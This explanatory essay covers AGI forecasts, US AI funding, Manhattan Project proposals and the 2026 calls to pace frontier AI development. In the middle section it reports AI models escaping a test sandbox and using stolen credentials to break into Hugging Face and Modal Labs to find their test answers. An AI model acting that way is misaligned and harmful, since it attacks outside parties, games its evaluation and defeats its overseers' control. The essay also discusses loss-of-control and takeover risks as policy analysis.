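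The growth rates were measurable, but translating computing into school grades was a loose analogy. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this and said that the "error bars are large". His main worry was that developers would run out of good text to train on. He thought they would probably get around the shortage by letting models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, but he saw a real chance that progress would stall.

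### How the objections and the dates have fared

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) first argued that the analogy's single scale from preschooler to expert hides differences between abilities. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in verse, which few teenagers can do, but it also invented court cases, which a teenager could be trusted not to do. The criticism was sound and still applies to systems that are excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others.

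Kannegieter's technical predictions did less well. He wrote that language models "can't reason", citing the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. Five months later OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 87.5 per cent on a version of those puzzles. He doubted that step-by-step reasoning would help much, but developers made it the basis of their next generation of models. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that their own work would be automated by around 2060, a date that now looks decades too late.

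His objection about errors was stronger. A research agent that makes something up and then builds on it can ruin a long project even if it is usually right. Agents still fabricate answers, which is one reason people still check and direct much of the work.

Aschenbrenner attached dates to political events as well as technical ones, especially in the chapter *IV. The Project*:

| Expected date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
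|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | Largely correct: models have proved long-open mathematical conjectures |
| 2026–27 | Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | A commission proposed one in 2024, but no consensus followed |
| End of 2027 | Models can do an AI researcher's work | Partly met, with a year left |
| Late 2026–2028 | A government AGI project is under way | No sign of one |
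| End of the decade | Superintelligence | Undecided |

The third row matters most, because Aschenbrenner's later forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This is well short of replacing a researcher, who plans months of work, but it is much closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to a forecast of 2060.

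The industrial forecasts were also roughly right in the first year. By mid-2025, total AI investment was close to what he had expected, while the size of the largest training clusters and AI revenue were somewhat below his forecasts.

Kannegieter's other concern was about policy, and better models would not resolve it, because even an accurate forecast could push a government into decisions it would regret. Leaders who think a contest for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, from nationalising laboratories to excluding foreign researchers. He thought an extra decade would allow time for safety research and building trust between governments.

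### A Manhattan Project without a date

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would have to take control of AGI development. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that only a state could manage the danger. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

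In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners had voted for. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the priority label that puts an order ahead of other work at a supplier's factory.

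The commissioners did not specify a sum or a date. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have known which kind of system it was paying for.

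The commissioners argued in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had told his colleagues to expect China's progress to surprise them at any moment, and not to wait for a warning from the intelligence agencies. This reasoning applies whether AGI is three years away or thirty, and no evidence about China's actual plans would count against it.

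Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the evidence for this was thin. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in a newsletter on AI and politics, found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's nearly 800-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The article also points out basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony for one of the commission's hearings, had given it an expert review of Chinese AI investment, institutions and regulation. China's published plans emphasized using AI far more than building AGI.

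Aschenbrenner's essays probably made the commission's proposal easier to take seriously, but there is no direct evidence that they prompted it. The timing fits, and Kuiken, like Aschenbrenner, wanted the work done through contracts with companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper government involvement, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing an idea that Silicon Valley had discussed for years into the mainstream. A commenter on the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought it may have mattered more that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had shared the essays online. But the commission's published recommendation does not cite Aschenbrenner, and Kuiken did not mention him when explaining where the idea came from.

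Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that, by the end of 2027, a national project could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, a scale that companies might otherwise reach around 2030. The project's yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during the Apollo programme, so money would not have been the main obstacle. Combining the companies' existing computers would alone bring progress forward by about a year.

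Critics doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI may be more like a general supply of intelligence that thousands of industries combine with their own tools. A government can keep what it makes with that supply secret without owning the whole industry, as it does with most military technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives the best argument on the other side, citing a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. That finding is a strong reason for the government to help guard AI laboratories, though a weaker reason for it to run them.

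Other specialists were less certain than Aschenbrenner. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI system of a specified, very advanced kind, assuming that it appeared in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a government-led project a 34 per cent chance, with a range from 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. The group thought a consortium more likely than nationalisation.

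In September 2025, about eighty officials and specialists, including two members of Congress, met in the Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers were sceptical of a traditional Manhattan Project for AI. They noted that predicted dates for AGI had often been wrong but had been getting closer. Many concluded that the government should stop trying to settle the date and take steps useful in any case, such as learning to test advanced models itself.

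### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration also described AI as a race but did not adopt the commission's project. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan listed more than ninety measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It set no date for AGI and, as a White House document, could not appropriate money.

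In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison recalls the commission's proposal, but the goal was different. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI could help with research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first version of this system, which the government already knew how to build. The order made the work subject to funding from Congress.

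Congress came closest to acting on a forecast of AGI in the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee was to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that existed, including AGI. It was to study how such systems might develop, what rivals were doing and how people could keep control, and to report by January 2027. Legislators evidently thought AGI was near enough to plan for, but a committee also costs very little, so creating one is sensible even for people who are unsure when AGI will arrive.

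The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, focused on adopting existing technology quickly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven leading projects, ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for planning, and wanted the newest commercial models in military use within thirty days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). His argument depended on what rivals might do with today's models. In 2017 the JASON advisers had warned the Pentagon that commercial software might not be reliable enough for war, and Hegseth in effect accepted that risk.

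### Public money and private money

The largest public sum connected with American AI in these years went to chip factories. In August 2022 Congress provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry through the CHIPS and Science Act, after a shortage of ordinary chips stopped car production lines and raised fears about dependence on Taiwan. The act passed before ChatGPT was released, and its supporters had sufficient reasons unrelated to AGI.

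Funding specifically for AI was much smaller. The tax and spending law of July 2025 included $150 million for the Department of Energy to prepare scientific data and develop AI models, and $250 million for AI at the Pentagon's Cyber Command. That month the Pentagon also announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the companies might receive far less than the $800 million total.

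The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, a category it had not previously shown separately. About 70 per cent of that was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.2 billion was for software to connect different systems, and only $200 million was for AI and automation technologies, so the request was not a sevenfold increase in AI spending. It shows that the Pentagon wanted many more drones, and the Pentagon could have concluded from the war in Ukraine that it needed them, without any forecast of AGI.

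According to Reuters, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The Pentagon's whole autonomy request for the following year was about 4 per cent of that. Investors and executives were betting their own money on rapid progress. By December 2026, Congress had not provided the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected.

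### Who gains from talk of AGI?

The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It says companies can justify almost any present drawback by promising a machine that will later solve everything, and that nobody can hold them to this promise because the definition of AGI keeps changing. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about data centres' energy use by suggesting that AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute also thinks that warnings about AI destroying humanity help the industry, because they make its products seem powerful and support an arms race with China.

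The forecasters had a financial interest in being believed. Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund that would profit if investors came to share his view, and company leaders needed enormous sums for computers. But not every company gained from treating AGI as an emergency. Nvidia stood to earn more if the US government became less alarmed and allowed it to sell chips to China. In 2026 several of the executives who had forecast rapid progress also called for slower development, which seemed to conflict with their commercial interests unless they hoped new rules would hurt their competitors more.

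As evidence that the claims were also wrong, the institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey does not settle the matter, because companies were also teaching models to reason in steps and use tools, as Aschenbrenner had expected. The institute also repeated some scholars' view that AI can only remix what people have already made. That view is hard to reconcile with the proofs models have since found, which mathematicians had sought for decades.

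The boldest company forecasts, such as AGI in 2025, were also wrong. Still, forecasts of rapid progress have generally been more accurate than those of the sceptics, and having something to sell did not make the forecasters wrong. The institute has a stronger argument about who benefited from government policy. It describes Washington as the industry's "chief enabler" through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. Judging by the budgets, investment was the smallest part of that help. Faster permits and lighter rules were worth more to companies that already had hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

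## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the government's answer

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help prepare for a slowdown in their own work. The employees saw AI advancing quickly and asked for more time, whereas earlier experts who thought powerful machines were close, such as Feigenbaum and Aschenbrenner, had wanted the government to develop them first.

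### The July letter

"Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (the frontier means the most capable models) and wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop those tools.

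The signatories were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design of their successors and each generation may build the next faster than people could. But in the letter they did not call for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future".

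A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised that its test had caused it. The models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

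Legislators could examine this incident themselves, unlike most forecasts. It showed that existing models would attack outsiders to get a better score. It was much weaker evidence that AI would soon improve itself out of control, the danger the letter emphasised.

To address the problem of China, the letter called for making the effort international. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful competitors, and many Americans feared their country would lose ground to China in the same way. Some experts proposed an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side limits itself and can check on the other.

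### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). When people first proposed a slowdown in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

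His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

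Companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take that time without losing its lead. But the best openly available Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, so a two-year delay would erase the lead unless China slowed down too. This is probably why he wanted to keep the chip export controls while negotiating, since they would slow China even without an agreement.

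In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The effect of this waiting period would depend on how fast AI was improving itself. Suppose a company needs nine months to develop each generation and does no useful work on the next one during the wait. A 90-day wait then lengthens the cycle by a third, to twelve months. If automation cuts development to one month, the same wait quadruples the cycle to four months. The rule would matter most in the runaway case that Amodei feared. However, companies would have an incentive to argue that a new model was not "much stronger" to avoid the wait.

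Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He favored pursuing an agreement with China but did not ask American companies to wait for one.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

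Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to go public, so a slowdown might protect its position. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules, but it does not explain why Altman and Musk, who were trying to catch up with Anthropic, would support a plan that only preserved its lead.

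Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, complained instead in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The lack of argument matters because a delay of a year or two is only enough if the remaining problems can be solved in that time.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

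On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, proposed basing a slowdown on AI's abilities instead of fixed dates. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, than give up human control.

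Pachocki suggested defining the limit on ability in terms of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is based on their geometric mean. A model that gives one correct word a probability of one in two and the next one in eight averages one in four, so its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum score that no model could go below without new safeguards.

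Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number that has fallen as models have improved. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company could use that method to make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This is a serious weakness because developers already rely heavily on such training.

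An agreement between American laboratories would also not restrict Chinese ones. If China joined, inspectors would need access to each country's best unreleased models to check the models' scores, and laboratories would have to trust the inspectors with that access. Amodei's embedded evaluators would face the same difficulty in China, but they could start work immediately inside American companies.

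### Why the Pentagon and the president refused

The Pentagon was hostile to such warnings even before Amodei's first essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that on 10 September the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed a widely shared warning by an Anthropic researcher and confirmed that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from the company. The two organisations had fallen out over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models, so the company was poorly placed to persuade the department.

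After the essay appeared, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the United States could do, both economically and militarily, and that the country must not lose. The department argued that a slowdown would give adversaries an opening, Népszava reported.

None of this contradicted Amodei's forecast. If AI could take over the internet within a year, an official might be even more anxious to have it before China did. Meink's argument was about the consequences of falling behind and did not address whether the Pentagon could control what it was hurrying to acquire. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, raised that question when he said that runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's. He thought the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one.

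President Trump was blunter on 26 September, at the end of a three-day visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to what he called hoaxes about climate change and Russia. He also rejected working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Trump saw the American lead as a reason to keep going, while Amodei thought it gave the country room to be careful. A large lead does make a short delay safer, so Trump's position makes sense only if he doubted the danger, as he evidently did.

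Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, had attacked the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, for example with rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. The concern is reasonable because risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators would cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they would cost Anthropic. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to companies that train the largest models. Even if the charge is true, Amodei could still be right about the danger. Karpf had been suspicious of the same commercial interest, but he thought it showed the need for regulation from outside the industry.

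### What security professionals thought

Many people who had worked in national security were more cautious than the Pentagon's leaders. On 2 September, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 people with national security experience. According to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department, and dozens of all respondents put the chance that people would lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more.

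The survey also compared the risk that respondents expected with the risk they would accept. The idea came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and whether to proceed anyway. A respondent might, for example, estimate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but tolerate only 1 per cent. A majority expected a risk equal to or greater than the most they would accept. They preferred to give safety more weight than speed, and would not have prioritised general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

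They disagreed about what losing control would look like and whether anyone would notice before it mattered, but they agreed that the government lacked an independent capacity to test AI systems. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, recommended that governments and companies build this capacity instead of putting more resources into the race. Their argument did not depend on any particular date for AGI, so an official who doubted short timelines could still accept it.

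The percentages may be inaccurate. The institute wanted the views of policymakers, military planners and technical experts, but it could not sample them at random because no complete list of them exists. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. A larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same bias, although the foreword presents the sample size as a protection against it. Even with a random sample of 100, a result of 55 per cent would be compatible with a true figure from about 45 to 65 per cent.

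The Future of Life Institute supported and partnered in the project. It had published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it had a view about the answer. Two of the survey's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in this kind of work, and that gives some reassurance about how they handled the numbers. The survey is good evidence that some people with security experience were seriously concerned, but poor evidence of how common that concern was inside the Pentagon, where it had clearly not become policy.

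### Moving the dates closer

By November some forecasters thought they had underestimated AI. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts believed superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. They reasoned that AI was speeding up research, including research on AI itself, and that this might create a runaway loop. Amodei had given the same reason for changing his mind about a slowdown. In earlier decades, optimists such as Simon had extrapolated from programs that solved puzzles, but by 2026 companies could measure how much of their own research AI was doing.

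Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compared that article and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months, and found that he had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

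If the same ratio applied to Amodei's warning, his six to twelve months would become six months to three years. A government might reasonably want safeguards on either schedule. But Todd's comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who did well in it may do badly if progress slows. It also concerns forecasts of what AI can do, which are easier to score than forecasts of how much harm or benefit will follow.

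Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focused on that second question in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They accepted that AI was transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on how long people and organisations took to change than on what AI could do. They took the automation of AI research seriously but did not assume that it would lead to superintelligence, partly because they saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

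Their argument is persuasive for most of the economy. A hospital or an army has to change its procedures, train its people and decide who is responsible before a better model makes much difference. The argument applies less well to the kind of attack Amodei described, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for any organisation to adopt them. The speed of defenders matters more for this kind of harm, and Kapoor and his colleagues called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI.

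Their view also weakens the Pentagon's case, because if armed forces take years to make good use of a new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days at the frontier is unlikely to decide a military contest. The Pentagon would have much more reason to worry if a small lead in AI research could quickly become overwhelming, as those warning of a runaway loop thought possible. Officials who dismissed that possibility had less reason to fear a brief delay.

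### What had changed by December

In the two months before the July letter, the government restricted several new models, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Officials were reacting to what finished models could do. Limits on who may use a model do not necessarily stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

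Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with an industry agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord set no limit on the speed of development and, as a voluntary agreement, could not appropriate public money. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

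The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Money for "super intelligence" in later budgets may therefore pay for an ordinary chatbot, and does not necessarily mean that officials expect machines to surpass people.

Some of Amodei's first step happened without a law. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups, keeping the right to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These evaluators can report that a company is moving dangerously fast, but they have no power to slow it down.

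The United States also made limited progress with China. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. Such a channel could be valuable if escaped agents crossed a border. The agreement did not commit either country to slower development, and Trump ruled out closer cooperation the day the two governments announced it.

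The leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The tighter American rule on Chinese access to advanced chips took effect that day. Xi risked little by making this call, since China was behind and would benefit from any American slowdown, but the US government did not test whether he would accept inspections.

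*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress in mid-September as divided and inactive on AI regulation. That week Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass new rules without delay. Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This was a demanding standard for a company to propose when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that the danger could arrive within a year. This may partly explain why his November outline gave the government more power.

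By early December, Congress had enacted none of his five principles. The measure closest to a vote was a set of stricter controls on chip exports, which members were considering in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Those controls would slow China's AI companies without limiting the pace of American ones.

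## When a public forecast can speed up or slow down a race

By December 2026, governments had increased, cut or redirected spending in response to expert claims about AI, and had sometimes made no visible change. The table compares nine cases. The evidence ratings reflect timing, decision papers, other possible causes and the funder's role in shaping the claim.

| Case | Claim | Who requested or promoted it | Public funding afterwards | Evidence that the claim caused this | Was the effect intended? |
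|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Useful machine translation was not in prospect | The agencies paying for the research | Fell | Moderate | Partly: the committee wanted money for linguistics |
| Lighthill, 1973 | General problem-solving programs were unrealistic before 2000 | Science Research Council | Reorganised; total unclear | Strong for the reorganisation, weak for the total | Probably |
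| Pentagon, 1969–1976 | Too little AI research had a near-term military use | Congress, then DARPA's director | Basic research fell | Weak for outside experts | Yes, by the director |
| Fifth Generation, 1981–1983 | Japan might soon lead in intelligent computers | Japanese planners and Western researchers | Rose in Britain | Good for Britain, weaker elsewhere | Yes |
| Missile defence, 1985 | Nobody could make the software trustworthy | Parnas, after leaving an official panel | Rose | None for the total, some for the design | No |
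| US defence AI, 2016–2021 | Narrow AI was ready to use; AGI was not close | Pentagon and Congress | Rose, but far less than the largest request | Weak | Partly |
| China, 2016–2017 | AI had entered a new stage and China could lead it | Academicians and the science ministry | Rose | Strong for research topics, moderate for the decision | Yes |
| AGI forecasts, 2022–2026 | AGI was a few years away | AI companies and a congressional commission | Small new sums | Weak | Partly: the commission wanted far more |
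| Calls to slow down, 2026 | AI was advancing dangerously fast | Staff and leaders of AI companies | No visible change | None yet | No |

Experts most clearly influenced how governments divided AI funding. The Science Research Council adopted Lighthill's categories, and China's State Council adopted all five of Pan Yunhe's lines of research. Borrowed lists like these are easy to recognise in policy documents. Experts' effect on total budgets is harder to isolate because wars, deficits and elections also change those totals, so it may have been larger than anyone can show.

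Pessimistic assessments preceded cuts only when the funders already had doubts, as Flowers, Heilmeier and the sponsors of machine translation did. Parnas was as damning as ALPAC, but he was addressing a government that feared Soviet missiles, and the budget doubled. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since historians tend to remember the reports that seemed to change something. But a simple calculation can help explain why the same claim might sway one government and not another.

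### A funding decision in four numbers

Suppose a state is considering a crash programme to build some new AI capability. Its decision depends on four numbers, all invented for this example:

- **q** is the chance that the capability arrives in time for the programme to matter.
- **d** is how much the programme would raise the state's chance of being first, if the capability does arrive.
- **V** is the value of being first instead of second.
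- **C** is the cost of the programme.

The state funds the programme if q × d × V is greater than C. In this example, d is 0.2, V is $1,000 billion and C is $30 billion. If the capability were certain to arrive, the programme would be worth 0.2 × $1,000 billion, or $200 billion. The state therefore breaks even when q, the probability that the capability arrives, is 30/200, or 15 per cent.

State A's experts put q at 20 per cent, which makes the programme worth $40 billion, so A funds it. State B's experts put q at 10 per cent, so the programme is worth only $20 billion to B, and B declines. Then B's officials notice A's spending and wonder what A knows. They raise their estimate to 16 per cent, which makes the programme worth $32 billion to them, and B funds it too. Together the two states have spent $60 billion, and if their programmes are equally good, neither has gained on the other.

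Neither A nor B can easily stop alone. If A quit while B continued, A would save $30 billion but fall behind, which it values as a $40 billion loss. If B quit alone, it would also save $30 billion but lose $32 billion. Both would be better off if they stopped together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

B's change of mind might be reasonable if A has private evidence. To move from 10 to 16 per cent, B only has to think A would be about 1.7 times as likely to launch the programme if the capability were near as if it were not. But if A acted on a public forecast that B had already taken into account, A's spending tells B nothing new about the technology, and B has counted the same forecast twice. In this way a forecast could draw in a government that had at first rejected it.

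The size of a change in the probability q matters less than whether it crosses the threshold at which a government will fund a programme. If the threshold lies between 14 and 16 per cent, an increase from 14 to 16 launches a programme, while an increase from 30 to 60 changes nothing because the state was already going to fund it. A forecaster who doesn't know a government's threshold cannot predict how a new estimate will affect its decision.

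### Warnings that AI is near and dangerous

The people who called for a slowdown in 2026 told governments that powerful AI was close and dangerous. In the example, the claim that it is close raises q, and the claim that it is dangerous lowers V, because winning is worth less if it may end in disaster.

If the warning doubles A's estimate of q to 40 per cent, the programme breaks even when V, the value of being first, is 30/(0.4 × 0.2), or $375 billion. A will still fund it unless the warning also lowers A's estimate of V from $1,000 billion to below $375 billion, a fall of more than 62 per cent.

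The warning may also draw in a state that would have stayed out of the race. Suppose B hears it before anyone has spent money, raises its estimate of q from 10 to 20 per cent, and lowers V from $1 trillion to $800 billion. The programme's value to B rises from $20 billion to $32 billion, so B funds it. A warning that doubles q weakens the case for a programme only if it also cuts V by more than half.

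Danger can even raise V, the difference between being first and being second, because officials who expect a rival to be careless may see danger as a reason to win. Katja Grace's essay *AI is not an arms race* (Time, 2023) describes the worry that if a cautious laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may decide everyone's future. If disaster is instead equally likely whoever wins, V falls in proportion to the chance of disaster, and A would abandon its programme only if it thought that chance was more than 62 per cent.

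Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race towards superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival would have good reason to prevent that to ensure its own survival, perhaps by force. The greater the advantage a government expects from winning, the more it should fear its rivals' reaction. This argument is less persuasive to someone who expects only a modest advantage, but that person also has less reason to race.

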